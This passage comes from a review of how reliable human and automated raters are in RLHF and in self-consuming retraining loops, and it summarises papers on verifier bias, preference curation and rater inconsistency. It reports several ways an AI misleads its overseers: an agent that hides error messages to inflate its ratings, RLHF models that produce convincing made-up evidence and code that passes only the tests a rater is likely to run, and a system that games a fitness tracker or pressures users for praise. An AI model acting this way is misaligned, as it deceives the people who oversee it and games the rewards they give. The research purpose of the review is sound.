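Feng and colleagues also had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, write news summaries, and compared ways of choosing which summaries to keep. They measured quality by how many words a summary shared with one written by a professional. Llama-3, the successor to Llama-2, scored higher as a summariser, but using it to choose summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. When Llama-2 was retrained on the summaries it chose from its own output, it did better than the original model. Its choices could help because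 it was picking from many more articles than it had first trained on, and tended to favour the ones it found easy. A model that writes better summaries is therefore not necessarily better at choosing them, which is a reason for caution about using the strongest available model as an automated judge.

### The knowledge centre

These results concern a single round of filtering. Yi and colleagues follow the loop over many rounds, with a verifier whose own idea of the truth may be slightly off. Their model is linear regression:

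y = x·θ* + noise

Here x is a list of known features, θ* is the list of true weights, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The developers make a first estimate of θ* from real data and then repeat three steps:

1. Generate artificial values of y from the current estimate, with fresh noise.
2. Ask the verifier about each point, and keep it if |y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.
3. Fit a new estimate to the points kept in this round, and discard everything earlier.

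The vector θ_c is the knowledge centre, the verifier's best estimate of the truth. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. A smaller radius r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier only answers yes or no and never has to state θ_c. Similarly, a plumber who could not write down a formula for how long repairs last can still tell when a claim about it sounds wrong.

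After one round, the expected squared error has three parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + squared verification bias

Synthetic variance comes from chance in the artificial sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of accepted points. Verification variance is the chance error from the original real data that remains after filtering. Verification bias is the systematic pull towards the verifier's mistaken centre. Filtering helps when it removes more variance than it adds bias.

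Their formula for a single average shows how accurate the verifier may need to be for a round to reduce the error. With 100 real measurements and a standard deviation of 1, the starting error is 0.010. Suppose there is plenty of artificial data and the verifier accepts values within 1 of its centre. One round reduces the error to about 0.006 if the centre is 0.1 too high, but raises it to about 0.13 if the centre is 0.5 too high.

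Theorem 4.1 of the paper describes the long run. Let θ_k be the estimate after k rounds, d the number of weights, and n_j the number of accepted points for each weight in round j. For retraining procedures of this kind there is a constant ρ between 0 and 1 such that

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) × E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + dσ² × Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

with the sum running from j = 0 to k − 1. The first term is the remaining influence of the starting estimate, which shrinks by a factor of ρ² every round. The sum is the sampling noise, in which older noise counts for less and less. If the accepted samples keep growing without limit, both terms vanish and the estimate converges to θ_c. The truth affects this bound only through the starting estimate, so its influence dies away too. In the example with a centre 0.1 too high, the squared error eventually climbs back to 0.010, which is where it began.

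The estimate moves because the verifier filters the artificial values unevenly. If these values form a bell curve around an estimate below the verifier's centre, the verifier removes more of the lower tail than the upper one, which raises the average. The cuts balance only when the estimate reaches the centre.

A simple recursion imitates this process:

x' = c + 0.7 × (x − c)

x is the current estimate, x' the next one and c the knowledge centre. Near the centre, the theory gives a factor of roughly 0.7 for a verifier that accepts values within about 1.8 standard deviations. Suppose the truth is 0, the starting estimate −2 and the centre 1. For example, the model might begin by understating the putty's temperature limit by 20 degrees, while the raters believe a figure 10 degrees too high.

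| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The error nearly vanishes after three rounds and then grows towards 1. A developer who stopped at round three would have an excellent model, but would need to know the true temperature limit to recognise when to stop. Someone who knew that limit could have corrected the raters instead. The pace of judging matters because a different factor changes when the best round comes, but it does not change the end point.

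The model's error is lowest partway through because the model and the raters start on opposite sides of the truth. If the model had started at 2, its error would have fallen steadily from 2 to 1 and stayed there, a lasting but incomplete improvement. If it had started at 0.5, closer to the truth than the raters, every round would have made it worse.

Yi and colleagues also show that the verifier must reject errors in both directions. If it rejects only values above some limit, the estimate drifts downwards indefinitely. A rater who marks down over-optimistic advice about repairs, but never over-cautious advice, might push a model towards claiming that no repair lasts.

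### Tests with images and summaries

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions by training an image generator on only 500 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A second network, trained to tell real digits from artificial ones, served as the verifier. For each digit, the researchers kept the 10% of new images that it rated most realistic. Over 40 rounds the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. Its best score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without the filter, quality deteriorated badly. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and the weakest eventually made the generator worse.

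The best verifier was trained on 60,000 real images and the generator on 500, so the verifier's judgements could give the generator a lot of new information. When the researchers gave the generator all 60,000 images at the start, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented collapse.

A different measure, based on how probable the generator makes real images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. The images continued to look sharper, so checking only the realism that the verifier judged would have missed the decline. The verifier tended to reject digits that were harder to generate.

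The test with text used a small language model trained on an eighth of the examples in XSUM, a collection of news articles with human-written summaries. In each round, the model summarized articles, and the researchers retrained it on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds, while the scores of a model retrained on unfiltered summaries fluctuated around their starting level. Neither test used human judges. The XSUM filter also relied on human summaries that the model had not trained on, which is more information than most raters have.

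### When raters choose favourites

Raters usually choose between answers rather than accepting or rejecting each one separately. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this kind of choice in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is an image generator that offers users four pictures, where only the picture a user picks goes into a later training set. In their model, the current generator produces K candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K, where the reward r measures how much users like an output. For two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use.

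The next generator then learns to imitate the picks. As K becomes very large, the result has a simple form:

new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r)

After t rounds, the total factor is proportional to exp(t × r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that RLHF would produce the same result from the original model with the penalty β set to 1/t. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to the original.

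In the earlier example, a hundred raters preferred the wrong putty answer, A, to the correct one, B, by 72 to 28. If the model initially gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, each round multiplies the odds in favour of A by 72/28, or about 2.57. The share of A rises to 39% after one round, 62% after two, 81% after three and 97% after five. It continues towards 100% rather than settling at 72%, which would reflect the division among the raters.

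When a model is retrained only on the answers picked in each round, the average of exp(reward) rises to the highest level available in the original model, and answers below that level disappear. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other. An answer that the original model would never write cannot appear, because its probability starts at zero and retraining only multiplies it. The improvement in each round also depends on how much the current answers differ in reward, so progress slows as those differences shrink.

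Mixing in real data prevents this collapse. If real data make up two thirds of every training set, every answer keeps at least two thirds of the probability it has in those data. If B outnumbers A four to one in the real data, B's probability can never fall below 53%. Ferbach and colleagues illustrate the effect with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept images that a classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the class. Because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, the classes became more and more unequal. When two thirds of the training images were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

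The theorem also holds if developers mix in output from the original model instead of real data. This stops the drift equally well, but it adds no knowledge of the world, so stability is not evidence that a model is getting closer to the truth.

### Raters who disagree, and raters who mislead

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the model to raters with different tastes. With many candidates, the loop maximises the average across raters of exp(reward), which gives strong preferences great weight. Suppose every rater gives answer A a reward of 1, while answer B gets 4 from the ten raters who have patched a joint and 0 from the other ninety. A has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.4. But the average of exp(reward) is about 2.7 for A and 6.4 for B, so B wins, and it would also win if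 the ten raters preferred it just as strongly because of a false belief.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because the model draws the differences in taste separately for each answer, as though a different person had scored each one. A real rater applies the same tastes to both answers in a pair. If the differences follow the same pattern for every answer, they do not change which answer wins.

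Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining only on selected outputs is unstable. Small changes in reward can lead to a completely different end point, because a tiny advantage compounds in every round. Adding reference data can stabilise the loop, but their proof for a limited number of candidates, K, requires reference data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of the training mix. That is over half with two candidates and over three quarters with four. Whether smaller shares are enough is an open question.

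*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a case where a company pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. The result depends on the covariance between exp(reward) for the honest users and exp(reward) for the saboteurs, across the answers the model currently produces. If it is positive, the saboteurs still favour much of what honest users like, and the theorem guarantees that the honest users' expected reward keeps rising. If it is negative, the guarantee fails and adding real data does not restore it, though this does not prove that the model must get worse.

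The same mathematics applies to sincere raters who judge by tone. If confident answers about plumbing are usually the accurate ones, these raters help even if they know nothing about plumbing. But the covariance depends on what the model currently writes. Once training has taught a model to sound confident about everything, tone may no longer indicate accuracy, and raters who were useful in the first round may be useless or harmful in the tenth.

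Models also learn from each other's output, since much of it ends up on the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other's output. If both use enough real data, the pair settles at a unique stable point. But more human curation can make a model match its own users' preferences less well, whereas in the earlier theory of an isolated model it always helps. When one company's raters change its model, they also change the data that the other model learns from. The other model's output then feeds back into the first model's training, and can change it in ways the raters would not have chosen.

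### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with good judgement can still go wrong if she can't see something important. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did and rates the outcome by its average value across everything that might have happened, given what she saw. RLHF then trains the system to maximise this apparent value, which may differ from the true value.

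Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that installs software while the user sees only a log of messages. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and installation fails half the time. An agent that reports everything earns an average rating of 0.5, which is accurate. Another agent hides error messages, so its log always looks clean. If the rater thinks a clean log means a 90% chance of success, this agent gets 0.9 every time, although it fails just as often. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent looks better than a reference agent and the rater overestimates it more. The rating is the same whether or not the installation worked, so it can't be used to detect failures.

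The opposite problem is called overjustification. Suppose two agents always succeed. One leaves a short log. Its work is worth 1, but the rater cannot be sure it succeeded and gives it 0.6. The other prints pages of messages that prove it succeeded. The user finds these annoying, so its work is worth only 0.8, but the rater can see that it succeeded and gives it 0.8. Training therefore favours the second agent. The rater now underestimates the agent less, but the user gets a worse result.

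Lang and colleagues prove that if training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value, and that behaviour is not truly the best, then it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with the best. A behaviour's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's overestimation minus her underestimation. The chosen behaviour looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the chosen behaviour. The rater must therefore overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

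If the developers know exactly what the raters could see and how they form their beliefs, they can sometimes infer the true values from the ratings. In other cases, different values would produce identical ratings, so collecting more ratings would not help. The rater of the two putty answers is an extreme case, because she never sees the joint.

### Where language models differ from the theorems

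None of these theorems describes a full-scale language model. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their regression has one correct list of weights, while there may be no single correct model of language. Raters are also better at some subjects than others. They might be accurate about copper pipe, off by ten degrees about putty and very inaccurate about tax law, which would give them something like a different knowledge centre for each subject.

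For their main results on picks, Ferbach and colleagues assume that the model can represent any pattern of answers exactly and learns it from unlimited data. In a real network, advice about pipes and advice about gutters come from the same parameters, so training on one can change the other. The convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues requires a bowl-shaped training objective with a single lowest point. The training objectives of large neural networks do not have this shape, though Zhang and colleagues report that their findings held up in experiments without it.

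Many of the theorems also assume that the loop runs forever. Developers run a limited number of rounds, usually keep other training data, and often penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. A commercial model could therefore be near round one or round three of the table, and nobody can tell which from the ratings. RLHF also moves the model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, which may not be the ones the raters would have chosen.

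The results about the knowledge centre also assume that it never moves, but raters learn too. Suppose that reading the model's answers moves the raters' estimate of the putty's temperature limit a tenth of the way towards the model's in every round. Starting from −2 and 1 as before, the model and the raters meet at 0.25. They would still meet there if the putty could really withstand another twenty degrees, because the true limit has no effect on either estimate. Now suppose the raters also hear from homeowners whose joints have leaked, and that this moves their estimate a fifth of the way towards the truth in every round. The model and the raters can then both settle only at the true limit, however wrong they were at the start.

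## Experiments that check raters against known answers

The theorems about retraining take the raters' accuracy as given. To measure it, experimenters need a better way of finding the right answers than the raters have, such as running a program many times or reading a story without a time limit. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. Critics have since found serious faults in the 2024 experiment, and newer work has also tested experts and automated judges.

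### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, hired native English speakers through the study-recruitment site Prolific to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusal to do the task. A different group scored the same texts overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most and false statements much less, so a text could contain false statements and still score well.

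That estimate relies on the workers noticing false statements. To test this, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. They then checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves and treated their own marks as correct. The workers reported too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. However, the workers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

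The gold labels here are the opinions of three people who knew what they were testing and who acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more confident. At any given quality score, a version of Llama-2 that Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data sounded more assertive than the other models. This is consistent with RLHF teaching models to sound confident, but one model is weak evidence for it.

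### Wrong answers that win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In their reading task, a rater saw a story, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged somewhat under 4,000 words (about 5,000 tokens), so few people could have read one through in that time. The answers treated as correct came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

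In the coding task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The gold label was whether the program passed every test in the benchmark, which has an average of 34 per problem. In each task, raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF.

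| Task and source of the reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on votes from Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Coding, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

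After RLHF, raters approved more answers, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three settings, but the answers were barely more often correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so better answers cannot explain the rise in approval. In the first setting, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the coding task, they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

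After RLHF, the reading model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. One of these programs passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and its mistake was easier to find.

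The training behind these results, which seem to show that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, had a serious fault. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) describe problems in its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the reading model received only the opening of each story. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate that 86–88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

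Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama-2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

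Chandna and colleagues found faults in the other two settings too. The other reward model for the reading task had not seen the stories either, and the training for the coding task cut off the end of about a third of the problems. They retrained the model in only one setting and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. But their results make it doubtful that ordinary RLHF raises approval of wrong answers by anything like 24 percentage points. The figures from the human study still measure how often people in a hurry accept a well-argued wrong answer, whatever produced the argument. The faulty setup for the reading task is also a very pure text loop, because the reward could depend on the argument but not on the story, and training improved the argument without improving the answers.

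### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many rating projects have no gold labels, so they report how often raters agree. Suppose Ann and Bea judge 100 pairs of plumbing answers. They both choose the right answer in 60 pairs, both choose a confident wrong answer in 30, and split on the other 10, where each is right five times. They agree on 90% of the pairs, but each is right on only 65%. Now suppose Carl and Dan are each right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on about 64 pairs and both wrong on about 4, so they agree on only 68%. Choosing raters by agreement alone would therefore favor the less accurate pair.

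Asking more people may not help, because a majority vote amplifies whichever judgment most raters lean towards. In the Arena setting, raters approved 46.7% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% afterwards. If every wrong answer had the same chance of fooling each rater, a majority of three would approve about 45% of them before RLHF and 79% afterwards.

Agreement is also hard to interpret when most answers get similar scores. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), trained raters scored 5,364 answers from nine language models on six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness, with three raters for each answer. All three gave the same score 81% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both figures can be right because raters who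 give most answers the same score will often agree by chance. If three people independently gave top marks to a random nine in ten answers, all three would agree 73% of the time.

A more experienced team also scored 210 of these answers, and the ordinary raters matched its scores 91% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the ordinary raters understood the scoring guidelines, but weaker evidence that they knew the facts, since both teams could share the same false belief about, say, a putty's temperature limit.

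People can make the same errors because they have seen the same suggestion. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If a developer shows raters an automated judge's verdict and then measures how well they agree with it, part of the agreement comes from their having seen it.

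Raters may contradict their own earlier judgments. In the small study of repeated comparisons described earlier, people chose the same answer only 68% of the time after three days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair scored by one person. In 136 of the pairs, about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same stock reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

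In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is. In one extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When two requests meant the same thing, a person's ratings of them were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings, so their errors did not fully cancel out.

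Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given very different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 57% of these cases to the person having no real opinion about the exchange. They had selected the cases for their inconsistency, so this figure does not estimate the share of all ratings that are meaningless.

A rater who gives two different verdicts on the same factual question must be wrong at least once, unless the facts have changed. But a consistent rater can still be inaccurate, for example by always picking the longer answer.

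### Experts, crowd workers and long answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested what difference hiring experts makes to ratings, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs.

Jha then looked only at the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups named opposite winners in 9.2% of these, or about 265 pairs. If one answer really was better in each of those 265 pairs, then two people agreed on the wrong answer every time. Jha found a similar rate, 8.5%, when comparing a benchmark's own authors with experts they had recruited for a different dataset. The 2,885 pairs are probably easier than average, since each group was unanimous about them. Across all the pairs, estimates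 range from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one counts split groups.

Neither dataset contains facts that could show which group was right. A plumber's view about putty deserves more weight than a passer-by's, but some of the 9.2% may reflect taste, and a plumber may be no better at judging which answer is more pleasant to read. Given these figures, one expert's choice can't be treated as ground truth, at least for general questions like those in MultiPref.

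Averaging can also hide differences between individual judgements. Jha found that the experts and the crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order. With ten evenly spaced models, however, he estimates an 86% chance that changing the group of raters would change the order. Jha suspects that these differences affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual comparisons, but he did not train one to test this.

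In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the missing-answer problem by using material whose correct ranking was set in advance. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, with instructions that asked for excellent, good or intermediate performance on qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. The work was judged by 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For some tasks a lawyer compared two versions at a time, and for others they scored each version against a rubric, a checklist written beforehand by legal experts. The lawyers could take up to 20 minutes over each judgement, but the median was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 for a rubric.

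When the lawyers compared two versions, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores ranked that version higher only 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50%. One reason is that the two versions got the same score on about three quarters of the checklist items. The rubrics may have left out what made the better versions better, so the result does not show that rubrics are worse than comparisons in general.

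The better versions also tended to be longer. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality version in some pairs to reverse which version was longer, then asked returning lawyers to judge 300 of these altered pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it. If the same share applied to all the comparisons, removing the effect of length would reduce the lawyers' advantage from 16.9 points to about 6, so they would have picked the better version about 56% of the time.

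Not all of that is bias. A memo that covers an exception is longer than one that omits it, and a client would be right to prefer the longer one. The built-in order also ranks only the instructions Claude was given, which may not match the quality of the memos. Claude could have followed the instruction to be excellent and still got the law wrong, and a lawyer who correctly chose the "good" version would then have been marked wrong.

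### Automated judges against people

Yang and colleagues gave the same material to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. In a preliminary check, it preferred the excellent version to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, and the good version to the intermediate one in 67. The lawyers recovered the built-in order about as often. But within each task, the order of quality implied by GPT-5.4's comparisons had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the order implied by the lawyers', which suggests that the model and the lawyers made different mistakes.

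Other studies of legal work disagree about how far automated judges can replace people. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They scored 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100 on the written judgment, and another language model's marking differed substantially from the human examiners'. *BriefMe* (2025) reports a more favourable result for legal briefs. When ratings of argument summaries were themselves graded, an automated judge's ratings received an average grade of 4.6, while the averages for human assessors ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. These grades are also opinions, so they do not establish that the automated judge was right about the briefs.

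Automated judges have some biases that people don't have, or have less reason to have. The best studied is a preference for their own writing. It is hard to measure, because a strong model may give its own answers high scores for the good reason that they are better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore used the human scores as a baseline. Simplified, their formula is:

judge's score = a constant + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for related models + error

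In one illustration, the judge's score is 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 if the answer is the judge's own. If human raters give two answers the same score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other model's 0.40. In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models from the same company, higher than the human scores would predict. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and the small model Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. All of these models are now old, so newer judges may behave differently.

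If a judge like GPT-4o filtered its own output for retraining, its knowledge centre would partly reflect its own writing habits. The loop might then settle quickly, because the model would start close to that centre. Using another company's model as the judge would reduce this bias, but would not supply facts that neither model had learned.

Other errors come from how the developer asks the question. Jha used three freely available models from two companies to judge pairs of answers from MultiPref, and swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict in 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. All three models agreed with the crowd workers more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Their developers may have trained them on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha had no training records to check. A judge scored on its agreement with crowd workers can do well by sharing their mistakes.

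### Questions that the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues studied whether an automated judge can recognise a right answer that it could not have produced. They introduced a set of finance questions and 1,200 model responses labelled by people. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions that they could not answer themselves. Giving them a high-quality reference answer written by a person greatly improved their agreement with the human labels and reduced their preference for their own output.

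This suggests that the judges could compare answers but lacked the fact they needed. Without the temperature limit of epoxy putty, a judge has to choose between the two answers about the leaking joint by how plausible they sound. Once a person writes down the limit, the judge only has to check which answer is consistent with it. The information came from the person, and the judge made it easy to apply to thousands of answers.

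Some judges also fail to grade by a reference answer that conflicts with their own. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told thirteen judges to grade answers by whether they matched the reference. On a set of science questions, with false references drawn at random from other questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, but GPT-5 only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The difference almost vanished when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, so the judges were able to follow the instructions. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem.

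GPT-4o's reliance on its training over the references is defensible here because the references were false. But it might also override a true reference that was newer than its training. If the manufacturer reformulated the putty and somebody gave the judge the new temperature limit, it might mark correct answers wrong because they contradicted the old one. GPT-5's result suggests that newer models may largely avoid this problem. Size alone did not fix it, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family, possibly because what they had learned was harder to override.

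Developers can also use a small number of gold labels to estimate an automated judge's errors and correct a much larger number of its verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, no such correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 gold labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge, and the reductions in the paper's experiments were smaller still. This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no more accurate judge available.

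### What accuracy leaves out about the rater

A rater's score against gold labels doesn't show how she learned the answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the story contained everything a rater needed, and the people who made the gold labels knew more than the timed raters because they had longer to read it. A language model with the full text could have had the same information, and training did make the model more accurate once Chandna and colleagues supplied that text. In the coding task, by contrast, raters could run a program and see what it did, but the recorded verdict doesn't show whether a rater relied on the result or on a guess about the code.

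Expertise is no better as a sign of first-hand knowledge. A lawyer with ten years' experience has seen how judges react to a weak argument, but has also spent those years reading cases and statutes, many of which are probably in the training text of language models. Yang and colleagues recorded lawyers' years of practice and field of law, but these don't show how much a lawyer learned from practice and how much from reading. The lawyers did better making comparisons than using rubrics at every level of experience, though the difference was smallest among the most senior.

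The same goes for the people who write reference answers. A finance specialist might have learned from a failed deal how a company should report its stake in another business, or might have copied the rule from a textbook. Either way, the reference would help an automated judge equally. But if the textbook is already in the model's training text, only the lesson from the deal could add anything new.

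Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. A plumber who has repaired hundreds of joints may choose the wrong answer because it is well written and she has only three minutes, even though her experience would have helped if she had stopped to think about it. To find out what first-hand experience adds, an experimenter would need to ask a question that no document answers, such as whether a joint patched last week is still dry, and compare raters who had looked at the joint with raters who had only read about such repairs.

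## Experiments that let judges see evidence or outcomes outside the text

A homeowner who puts putty on a leaking joint finds out within weeks whether the advice was good, but the rater who approved it usually never does. Researchers have tried to give judges more to go on than the answer itself. Some showed them sources or told them how things turned out, and others chose judges who had already worked on the problem.

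### Judging before and after the consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, use the word "prejudgement" for what most raters do, which is to use their expertise to decide whether an AI system's proposal is good before anyone has acted on it. They contrast this with grounded rewards, which measure the action's effects. A developer could reward a health assistant when the user's resting heart rate falls, or a Spanish tutor when the student does well in an exam. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits how good a system can get, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. A system trained on the expert opinion of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and they think it could have moved beyond that only by testing its ideas against the world.

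People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is describing a consequence, while an expert who reads the recipe and expects a good cake is predicting the result.

Whether a judgement comes after the consequences and whether it adds anything to the training text are separate questions. The rater who once had a wet floor judges the two putty answers before anyone has followed either, but she may still be adding an observation that nobody wrote down. A homeowner who tries putty and reports a leak gives a grounded reward, but the report adds very little about putty in general if a thousand forum posts already describe the same failure.

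*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a published reply, agrees that powerful future systems will probably learn from experience, but objects that a signal can come from the world and still measure the wrong thing. If a system were rewarded for improving a user's fitness as measured by a wearable step tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, which would raise the step count without making the user fitter. Reports from people have the same weakness, because a system could pressure someone who ate a cake into saying it was good. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback gradually adjust which measurements count towards the reward. The reply argues that this doesn't help if a capable system could exploit every available combination of measurements.

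The reply is mainly about the danger from systems far more capable than today's, but the tracker example also matters for ordinary training. A reward that depends on an event gives information about that event, but somebody still has to make sure it is the event people care about.

*Thoughts on Sutton* questions whether learning from text and learning from rewards are so different. It describes imitation as reinforcement learning in very short episodes, in which the model guesses the next fragment of text and gets a reward for how well it predicted the real one. It concedes that this teaches the model only what a person was likely to say. The event that determines the reward is a person writing a sentence about, for example, putty coming off a pipe, rather than the putty actually coming off.

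### Judges who can look things up

The easiest way to give raters more evidence is to show them sources. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a text-only web browser. They trained it to collect quotations while it browsed, so that raters could check its claims against the sources. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time to those of the people who had demonstrated the task, and 69% of the time to the top-voted answers on Reddit. Nakano and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable model might choose sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources did not fairly represent the evidence.

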